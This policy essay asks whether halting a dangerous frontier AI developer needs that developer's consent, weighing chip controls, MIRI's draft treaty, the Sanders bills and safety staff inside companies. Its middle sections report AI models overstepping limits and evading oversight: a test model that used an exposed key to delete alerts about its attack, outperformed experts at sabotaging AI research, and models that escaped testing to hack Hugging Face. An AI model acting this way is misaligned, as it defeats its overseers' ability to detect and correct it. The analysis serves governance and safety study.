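# Does stopping a dangerous AI developer require that developer's cooperation?

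## What it means to stop a developer, and what counts as cooperation

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some people believe that one or more of these companies is on course to cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The main worry, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe it in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, is that AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended could disempower humanity, and that once AI can do AI research, the change may come too fast for anyone to prepare. Plenty of people disagree because they think that killing everyone would be very hard, that few people would want to do it, and that many would work to prevent it as the danger became apparent.

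Those who do hold the belief have to work out how to stop a company that may not want to stop. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon and works on the team behind the forum LessWrong, gave one answer in a 2024 comment there. Raemon wrote that OpenAI is "on track to destroy the world" and that stopping it "will somehow require their cooperation at some point". Raemon therefore did not want to burn bridges totally. Burning bridges here means acting so that either you or the developer will no longer deal with the other.

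The comment appears under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a post by yams, Carson Jones and colleagues from 24 May 2024. A week earlier, the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement had become public. The agreement barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity likely worth millions of dollars.

Most of the comment is much harsher than the line about bridges. Raemon saw about a 40% chance of concluding, four years later, that alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems do what their makers intend) should simply have stopped working at OpenAI. The more likely outcome, Raemon thought, was still to favour treating the company as a "manipulative adversary by default". That meant no working there and no dealings without a concrete plan for doing good, scepticism even about such plans, and no free resources such as a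 stand at a job fair. Raemon still wanted some stated terms on which people might deal with OpenAI again, but couldn't think of anything obvious the company could do to regain trust.

Raemon had also talked to people at several developers in 2023, while writing *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a post on why an AI company would struggle to pause itself. Anthropic's leadership seemed like it might be worth investing in. At OpenAI, the impression was that nobody should bother trying to change the culture. At all the companies, the people Raemon met mostly hoped for standards that could one day become regulations, because a company finds it harder to back out of a regulation than a voluntary commitment, which it can withdraw without legal penalty.

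Three views compete in this dispute:

- The cooperation view: stopping a developer will at some point need its consent or its assistance.
- The compulsion view: a workable plan must succeed even if the developer refuses consent.
- The conditional view: one should oppose the developer by default and state what would earn renewed dealings. The price is usually a costly signal, an act that a developer would be unlikely to take if its good intentions were false.

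Raemon holds both the cooperation view and the conditional view. They are compatible because the cooperation view is a claim about what a plan will need, while the conditional view is a policy for how to behave in the meantime. Even the cooperation and compulsion views can both be true, if a plan requires a developer's help but not the developer's agreement.

Written out, the argument in the comment goes like this:

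1. OpenAI is on course to cause a catastrophe, so somebody has to stop it.
2. Stopping it will at some point require its cooperation.
3. Burning bridges would lose some of that cooperation.
4. So one should not burn bridges completely.

Raemon did not state the third step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Raemon (2024) gave a reason for the second step in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, written in July 2024 during a dispute over whether a careers charity should advertise OpenAI's vacancies. Raemon argued that regulating the company from outside probably won't be enough, because it is "too hard to specify" what actually matters for safety. Whether that reason works depends on what "stopping" and "cooperation" mean, and people use both words quite differently.

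### Three kinds of stopping

The mildest way to stop a developer is to block a release. This keeps a model from the public but does not restrict internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how long internal deployment can precede release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available in-house from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, and then released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. A regulator that blocked the release on 7 April would have acted six weeks too late to address the risk of what the model might do inside Anthropic.

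Models used inside a company are also a concern. They often have access to the machines and code that train their successors, to security controls, and to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the developer can't control how a stolen copy is used. Some staff work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters. Delaney and colleagues add that a company whose model greatly speeds up AI research may become reluctant to release it for fear of helping competitors. A ban on release would have little effect on such a company.

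Halting training and internal use goes further. Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a model that already exists) and on post-training (further training that adapts a finished model). The distinction matters mainly when the dangerous model already exists, because a ban on new training runs then comes too late and anyone who wants to stop the model has to restrict inference.

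The most ambitious kind of stopping is to keep anyone from building the dangerous system, which involves far more than a single developer. If OpenAI halts, its rivals carry on, and as Raemon pointed out in the 2023 post, researchers who disagree with a pause can quit and do the same work elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore argues for a worldwide halt on frontier development that could last decades. It first calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects anywhere if needed. Raemon's *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* (February 2026) asks readers to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty to stop research on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The march goes ahead only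 if 100,000 people sign up.

Pacing is a weaker aim than any halt. It means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances.

Anyone who accepts the first step of Raemon's argument should find blocking a release inadequate on its own, because a company that is about to destroy the world can do so with a model it never sells. Preventing this would require at least stopping the company's training and internal use and, unless it is far ahead of everyone else, stopping its competitors as well.

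### Who can act on a developer

Many parties have some leverage over a developer, meaning they can change what it does by granting or withholding something it wants.

- Its board can dismiss the chief executive, though a board may know surprisingly little. OpenAI's learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, according to Helen Toner, who sat on it.
- Staff can refuse work, resign, or report what they have seen.
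- Investors can hold back money, which matters more the faster a company spends it.
- Chip makers and cloud companies supply the computers. Barnett and colleagues consider these the main point of intervention, partly because advanced chips come from only some dozens of plants.
- Courts can order a company to do something or to refrain, once somebody brings a case.
- Governments can license, inspect and forbid, and they can give orders to the suppliers as well as to the developer.

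Safety researchers and campaigners, the people Raemon was advising, are not on this list unless they are also staff. They can directly withhold only their labour and their good opinion. To do anything stronger, they have to persuade someone on the list, most obviously a government. This makes "should we burn bridges with OpenAI?" a slightly odd question, since the people who have a relationship with OpenAI to lose are mostly not the people with the power to stop it.

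### Consent, compliance and assistance

Consent means that the developer agrees to stop when it could refuse. The campaign StopTheRace.ai sought consent in March 2026. *Open Thread 424*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, advertised its protest outside the offices of major AI companies, which asked each company to promise to stop AI research if every other company did the same. The protest was confrontational, but it still asked for the companies' agreement. The march that Raemon advertised instead seeks a treaty that would bind the companies whether or not they agreed.

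A developer complies when it obeys a rule or order, whether or not it agrees. For example, a company can challenge an order in every available court, lose, and then comply.

Assistance means that the developer supplies information, access or skill that outsiders lack. Developers are currently in a strong position here because outsiders can see little of how they use their models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) reported that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California and New York have since passed laws that cover it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also touches on it. But Delaney and colleagues note that the two state laws require a developer only to describe how it manages the risk and to follow its own plan, and set no minimum standard for that plan. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*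 (2026) concludes that policymakers and the public still see too little to measure or govern these risks. If a dangerous internal model needed to be halted today, officials might well first learn of it from the company.

A government can compel some kinds of assistance. Barnett and colleagues list mandatory reporting of what models can do, outside evaluations, and audit teams placed inside the company. They see no technological hurdle to the first two and expect the audit teams to take significant effort. A similar arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems as an employee. Barnett and colleagues also list espionage and whistleblowers, which are both technically ready now and don't depend on management's goodwill. Expertise is harder to compel. An inspector can demand the records of a training run but may still need one of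 the company's engineers to explain them, and a resentful engineer can delay the explanation.

Combining the two distinctions gives a rough picture of what each kind of stop would require. The entries are judgements about what is plausible, and several are debatable.

| Kind of stop | The developer's consent? | Its compliance? | Its assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | No, if a government can forbid the release | Yes, and a breach would be hard to hide | Some, since outsiders have to learn of the danger before the launch |
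| Halting training and internal use | Only if nobody can enforce an order or cut off the computers | Yes, unless someone else shuts down the hardware; a breach could stay hidden | A great deal, since outsiders cannot see what is running |
| Keeping anyone from building the system | One developer's consent is not enough | Yes, from every developer, including ones that do not exist yet | Some, chiefly to keep weights and research secrets from spreading |

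The cooperation view looks strongest in the middle row, at least on assistance, and weakest against plans that target hardware. Barnett and colleagues assess one such plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Chip plants are few, expensive, large and fragile, and rival states could easily check that nobody was producing new cutting-edge chips. As a last resort, one state might even impose the moratorium alone. The plan would depend very little on OpenAI's attitude. But existing chips would keep running, so the moratorium's value depends on how early it starts. If OpenAI already has enough chips to build the dangerous system, somebody still has to deal with OpenAI.

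### Where the argument has gaps

If the cooperation view is right that nobody can halt a dangerous training run without the developer's records and engineers, then the authorities need the company to help and to obey, but not necessarily to agree. Tax inspectors rely heavily on a firm's own accounts, yet the firm does not have to consent to being taxed. Anyone who claims that the developer must also agree has to give a further reason.

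Raemon's remark about specification is probably the best argument that stopping a developer takes more than compliance. If nobody outside the company can write down what a safe developer would do, a developer may obey every rule and still build the dangerous thing. Preventing that requires people inside who are actually trying to avoid the catastrophe, which is much closer to consent than to compliance. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of stop. A limit on the number of chips a developer may run is much easier to write than a rule against making the model safe in the wrong way, which is nearly impossible to specify. But a chip limit may also forbid a good deal that is harmless.

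The unstated third step also needs support. Staying on good terms with a developer makes sense only if hostility reduces the particular kind of cooperation that the stop requires. Compliance with a court order should not depend much on whether the company likes the people who campaigned for the order. Help that a company gives freely could well end if the company is attacked, while help that the law demands might only become slower and more grudging. Consent is the hardest to predict, because an insulted company may refuse out of spite, or a frightened one may agree sooner than it would have out of goodwill. The organisers of the StopTheRace.ai protest were evidently counting on pressure to make agreement more likely.

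## The case that the developer's cooperation is needed

The only reason Raemon gave for thinking that a stop will require OpenAI's cooperation was that outsiders cannot specify what matters for safety. There are at least three other reasons: outsiders may not know what is happening inside the company, they don't have the model, and they may be too slow.

### Rules that miss what matters

To write a rule against dangerous AI, a regulator has to find a measurable feature that distinguishes dangerous systems from safe ones. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a system has goals its makers didn't intend. The regulator therefore uses a substitute, such as a test score, and a developer can meet that standard while its system remains dangerous.

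A dispute over California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is a good example. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the act requires major AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework, but the companies write the frameworks themselves. In February OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

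OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

If OpenAI is right about the wording, it obeyed the law with only a set of indirect tests in place of the missing safeguards. Other results make that somewhat worrying. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, against 53% for the previous coding model, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left exposed and used it to delete the alerts its attack had triggered. Apollo Research,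 an outside evaluator, found it better than human experts at sabotaging AI research, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model's inability to do harm. The model had been instructed to attack and sabotage in these tests, and its improved autonomy may still be too limited to matter. But a regulator who could enforce only the framework would have had no grounds to ask for more.

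A legislature could easily fix part of this by requiring the safeguards for every model with high cyber capability, regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI wrote the loose wording itself, so the episode is at least as good an argument against letting developers write their own rules as it is for needing their cooperation.

The lack of a good measure is harder to fix, but the developer lacks one too. In a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), a post about safety staff at careless companies, a former OpenAI employee thought it really hard to know which safety policies to adopt at present, and thought many of those that safety advocates had pushed for were mostly for show. A willing developer would still lack this knowledge, but could react to something no rule anticipated, for example by halting a training run because the results look strange. That seems to me the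 real advantage of willing cooperation over compliance with rules, and it matters more when the danger is harder to predict.

### What outsiders cannot see

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A ban on releases would not have covered this, because it happened during testing. In this case there was a victim outside the company. A model that broke out of a test and harmed nobody would give a warning without the damage, but the traces would probably all be on the developer's machines, and outsiders would find out only if someone inside told them.

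The natural objection is that the law can compel disclosure, and California has used that power. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in mid-November. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether these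 allegations are true, but none of these steps required OpenAI's goodwill.

A subpoena works best when investigators already know what to ask about. Bonta knew that Hugging Face had been a target. To catch incidents nobody has heard of, a state needs routine reporting, which depends on the company reporting properly. In September the Midas Project complained about OpenAI again, claiming that the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on "loss of control" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

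OpenAI's reaction to the hack also suggests that a developer can offer a state advice on regulation without having a friendly relationship with it. The company had opposed SB 53, but in August, the same month that Bonta announced the investigation, it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This might have been damage control, but OpenAI made the request while it was in serious trouble with the state.

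Outsiders can also learn from former staff how a company trains and tests its models, without asking management. One commenter on Shlegeris's post counted around six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Raemon guessed that OpenAI's exit agreement bound most of an earlier wave of departing researchers, so we can infer little from their silence.

Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date, and fewer people may know the important things in future. Another commenter suggested that once AI does most of the work, a company could run its most advanced project with a small trusted group and keep it secret from everyone else. Nobody outside that group could leak much. But this would also weaken the cooperation view, because friends elsewhere in the company would be less useful if they knew hardly more than the public.

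### Who holds the weights

Suppose a government knows about a dangerous model and wants to shut it down. The developer has the weights, and its engineers know where the copies are, which machines are running them, and what else will break when the model stops. Officials could cut the power to a data centre, but somebody could restart the model elsewhere from a single overlooked copy. An order to lock or delete the weights therefore depends on the developer having a complete list of copies.

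The developer's custody of the model weights also matters for preventing theft. When Raemon asked the careers charity 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs, the manager of its job board replied that security staff there would be doing good work even if the company were reckless. I find this convincing, but it gives little support to the view that cooperation is needed. Even a reckless company wants to keep its models from competitors, so it has its own reasons to guard the weights, whatever safety advocates think of it.

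The main alternative is to take control of the hardware. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. It works roughly like this:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
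3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is running.
4. They limit the connections out of these buildings so severely that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and they search the people who leave.

The developers would still train models but would no longer have sole control of them. By the project's estimate, a country that hid the other 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to build anything decisive.

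All this depends on a treaty that doesn't exist and on monitoring technology that Alexander thinks is one to two years away. Until then, shutting down every copy will require the developer's own engineers. They don't have to agree with the shutdown, but they do have to carry it out competently, and it would help if they were honest about the copies.

### The decisive weeks

Legislatures are slow, and even California's energetic attorney general took from August to November to go from investigation to lawsuit. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. Alexander worries that the world could go from basically normal to completely under the control of such a system within a year or two, and that "even a nimble and competent government" would struggle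 to respond.

Many people don't expect this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the project's scenario so implausible that it was difficult to know where to begin. There will be time to legislate if Lee is right, but if the forecasters are right, the only people who both know about the problem and can act on it could, for a few weeks, be people who work for the developer. They would have to choose to stop, because nobody would be forcing them to.

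A legislature can prepare for this by giving an official standing power, in advance, to order a halt within hours, which is part of the "Off Switch" proposal. Governments can also surprise people. Mowshowitz remarks that the American government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. But an official with this power must still find out when a halt is needed, which is the information problem again. The law could instead include an automatic trigger, but somebody would have to specify it.

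The cooperation view has a problem too, because a developer would have the most to lose by stopping in the weeks when it is about to build the most powerful technology in history. By then, years of friendly meetings with safety researchers might not do much to persuade it to stop.

### Working inside an unwilling company

Some safety researchers would rather rely on a few people working inside the developer than on management's goodwill. Shlegeris, who works on methods for containing untrustworthy AI at the research group Redwood Research, describes four levels of caution a developer might show. The most careful developer would want less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they were trying hard to escape. The second is a reasonable developer in a huge rush. The third is an unreasonable developer in a rush, which is bad at safety and unwilling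 to put much effort into it. The fourth is a developer in an existential war, which doesn't care whether the AI or the enemy wins.

The post is mainly about the unreasonable developer. It imagines ten employees who are really worried about AI systems turning on their makers, at a company that only pays lip service to the problem. Shlegeris thinks they could substantially reduce the risk by doing three jobs:

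- gathering concrete evidence of danger, so that more people at the company take it seriously
- putting in place safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape or do damage
- researching how to build a model that people could safely trust with further work.

The ten have very little political capital, so they plan to make themselves easier to tolerate than to fire. Their safeguards must be cheap and barely inconvenience anyone else, because colleagues will undo anything that slows their own work. Outside researchers can help by developing methods the ten can use without much money or permission.

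Commenters on the post were sceptical about how much ten people would get done. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. One critic started from 1%, since ten people are 1% of a thousand researchers, then cut it to 0.3% because the company would value their work less than everyone else's. The critic thought the ten could do useful safety work even with 0.3%, but that "approximately zero" useful measures would leave everyone else's work undisturbed, with the possible exception of after-the-fact monitoring of how staff use models internally. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need serious hustle and political savvy, which safety researchers don't typically have.

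Even if the ten researchers do well, they can't stop the company. OpenAI's own board could not keep Sam Altman out of the chief executive's job in 2023, so ten researchers should not expect to overrule management. They could make the company somewhat safer as it carries on, and perhaps give outsiders an early warning. This makes sense as insurance in case nobody manages to stop the company.

The presence of safety researchers may also make the company look better than it is. Raemon worried that OpenAI would attract safety researchers and use them for "safety-washing", while doing the minimum needed to look good. One commenter in that discussion was 55% confident that a safety job at OpenAI had much to do with existential safety, and gave only a 25% chance that it did more good than harm in that respect. Another commenter thought 55% was too low. These are guesses, but anyone considering such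 a job should probably make their own estimates. The benefit depends on the person and the role, while the company gets some of the credit just for having a safety team.

How much the ten matter also depends on what governments do. *AI 2040*, whose authors include Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, according to Tremlett (2026), in *AI 2040*, sets out five possible plans. Mowshowitz summarises them, and they differ a lot in how much they ask of a developer's goodwill:

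| Plan | What happens | How much depends on the developer's goodwill (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| S | Everyone shuts down frontier development | Little |
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other | Little on whether to slow down, more on honest reporting |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects to buy time | Some, since somebody has to use the time well |
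| C | The leading developer uses up its lead to be more careful | A great deal |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Almost everything, including whether the ten can work at all |

Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly still on Plan D. Greenblatt doesn't expect Plan A to happen but thinks it is worth pushing for, partly because even a badly executed version would bring some verification and transparency. Someone who shares that pessimism has good reason to want ten people inside each company, and much more reason than someone who expects a shutdown.

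### Why safety advocates stayed friendly

People in AI safety argued for good relations with AI companies well before the current disputes. In 2022 Alexander considered why safety advocates didn't treat these companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. One reason was that people worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alexander also thought that shaming the companies would do most damage to those that responded to it, and hand the lead to Facebook or China, which he expected to care less about safety. The friendly companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Hostility might also put off ordinary AI researchers, whom the safety field needed to recruit, and companies on good terms with advocates might help to draft regulation or agree to slow down near the end. Alexander thought the case for turning on them was pretty slim.

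In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023), a researcher who has worked on existential risk since the early 2010s, feared that attacks on OpenAI would teach every company to be less forthright. Critch thought critics attacked OpenAI more than other developers because it had released and said more. Critch felt positive about OpenAI overall, because its products had shown the public what AI could do and its conduct had matched its announcements. Critch also partly blamed advocates' rudeness to Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, for the decline in the quality of LeCun's public arguments about AI risk.

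Critch recommended being nice to OpenAI as part of a strategy that also included banning Microsoft from training large AI models at all. The same post puts humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI.

Some of the facts behind these arguments have changed. Critch relied on OpenAI doing what it said. Since then, the company's exit agreements have become public, many of its safety staff have left, and California has accused it of deceiving the public. Critch's worry about punishing openness still partly applies, because critics of GPT-5.3-Codex used OpenAI's published report. But under SB 53 a developer can no longer stay silent about its safety framework, so outsiders depend less on voluntary disclosure.

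Alexander has moved further, from saying in 2022 that an agreement with China sounded "really hard" to backing a plan built around one by July 2026. The reasoning is that China is losing the race and might welcome an enforced tie. If that is right, it removes much of the old worry that slowing the friendly companies would let someone worse win, since the plan slows everyone. The worry remains that hostility toward the companies would lose access and recruits in the meantime.

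### Which arguments need consent

The developer's consent may be needed because a danger could take a form that no rule describes, or arrive before anyone outside can respond. In either case, someone in charge at the developer would have to decide to stop without being told to. Better rules and standing emergency powers would reduce this need, but probably not eliminate it.

The arguments from information and custody support only the claim that a state needs the developer's assistance and compliance. A state can demand most of both from an unwilling company, and it can get some of the assistance from former employees.

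If consent is necessary, it must come from whoever can halt the work. Junior researchers can't give it, however friendly they are, and a chief executive who has been polite to safety advocates for years can still refuse.

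## The case that a workable plan must not depend on the developer's consent

If a chief executive can refuse to stop in the decisive weeks, one response is to take the decision away from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue for this. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A page in the book's online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, cautions people with influence in government against plans that involve negotiating with AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people whose plan needs OpenAI's Sam Altman to say yes are trying to do the wrong thing in the first place.

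The reasoning is that a good plan would end OpenAI's main line of work, which its executives will presumably resist, so a plan they like probably leaves the dangerous work alone. This is a decent rule of thumb with exceptions. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, cites two in its findings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These statements commit them to little while nobody else is pausing, and if a treaty did make everybody pause, their agreement would no longer matter much.

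Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that Altman could achieve much even if he cooperated. If he tried to shut OpenAI down tomorrow, they expect the company and Microsoft, a major investor, would oppose him and might well replace him. The board's failure to keep him out in 2023 is some evidence against this, but he had the support of Microsoft and most of the staff then, and he wasn't trying to close the company. Even if he succeeded, Yudkowsky and Soares think another company or country would build the fatal system instead.

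Their last complaint is that the executives of the top companies, as of 2025, did not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They based this judgment on public reports and private dealings.

All this suggests that a developer's consent would be hard to rely on and would not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that the companies should have no veto. They write that if a plan fails when Altman, the head of Google or the people behind DeepSeek say no, "it is no plan at all". This advice is useful only if some plan would work when the developers refuse.

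The page allows that a policymaker may really need a lab leader's input, and says the least bad choice is probably Hassabis, the only one whom Yudkowsky and Soares have seen consistently keep his word. They have low confidence in this recommendation and make it only relative to the other lab leaders. They add that some people say Hassabis scared them into founding rival companies. A policymaker can seek a lab leader's input without needing his consent, so this advice doesn't contradict the rest of the page. For most of the expertise, Yudkowsky and Soares would go to people who know how to make chips, build data centres and monitor foreign countries.

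### How a stop without consent would work

The most detailed version comes from MIRI's technical governance team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented the treaty at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

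The treaty starts with a legal limit on the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. Member countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ceiling is low enough that a lab could not lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

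To enforce the limit, governments have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few plants make them. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because, they argue, some owners would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

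Nobody could then keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would need roughly two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. So a small hidden cluster could do some training that ought to be monitored, but would take years to do training that is banned outright.

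Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored buildings were running existing models or training new ones. At first, they would need continuing physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of this checking, allowing fewer inspections and more freedom for harmless uses. The AI Futures Project's Plan A also puts chips in inspected buildings but lets frontier training continue there, whereas the MIRI draft stops large training runs.

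Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of each one. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances general AI or undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and governments would monitor the research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list in the medium-sized runs. A new algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

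Finally, the agreement has to be international. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could independently verify the other's conduct. Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A country caught building superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and then other unspecified means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

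MIRI's 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argues that even people who are unsure about the danger could support building the Off Switch before anyone decides to halt, since it would also help against terrorism and other threats. The agenda rates this route as having a low risk of loss of control of AI, misuse and war. It also considers countries slowing each other down by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, which would not require any company's consent either, but rates the risk of war in that case as high. These ratings are MIRI's own, and the Off Switch route is the one it favours. The agenda also lists that route's drawbacks, including that it is difficult to implement and is "not a complete strategy", since somebody still has to work out how to build advanced AI safely.

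### The Sanders bill

In September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The March bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, which the energy secretary could enforce with subpoenas and inspections. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. The bill was narrower than a ban on superintelligence in that existing data centres could carry on as they are, but broader in that the moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws on matters including product safety, job losses, electricity bills and union labour.

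The new bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, deals with the AI systems themselves. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. As reported by Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, its text bans anyone from building or deploying two kinds of system:

- one that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks
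- one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was stricter than the reported text. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the reported text, an AI that only equals human researchers might be legal unless it could also disempower humanity. Such an AI might already be able to speed up AI research enormously, and Scher and colleagues want to halt before that point.

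The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length is hard to predict, because a president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, while a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong it by accident.

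After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which usually means dissolving the firm.

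Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is at least partly right. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill by citing recent cases of AI escaping its makers' control and hacking other companies. Somebody who thinks today's models are already too dangerous may welcome a ban on them, but Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. The department would therefore have to decide how much deception is too much, and nobody can measure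 deception well. The limit on operations avoids this problem, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

The bill has not become law and isn't close to it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders was still urging the Senate to act after the November midterm elections.

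### Who would still have to cooperate

Neither the treaty nor the bill requires a developer's consent, but both require many people to obey or help. Chip makers have to say where their chips went. Data-centre owners, who are often not the developers, have to let inspectors in. The developer has to reveal what it is training, and the Sanders bill would rely on the developer to describe its plans truthfully. Inspectors with physical access can check some of this themselves, so the MIRI treaty depends less on honesty than a system of reports would. The treaty's research ban depends on individual researchers giving up their line of work and answering questions about it.

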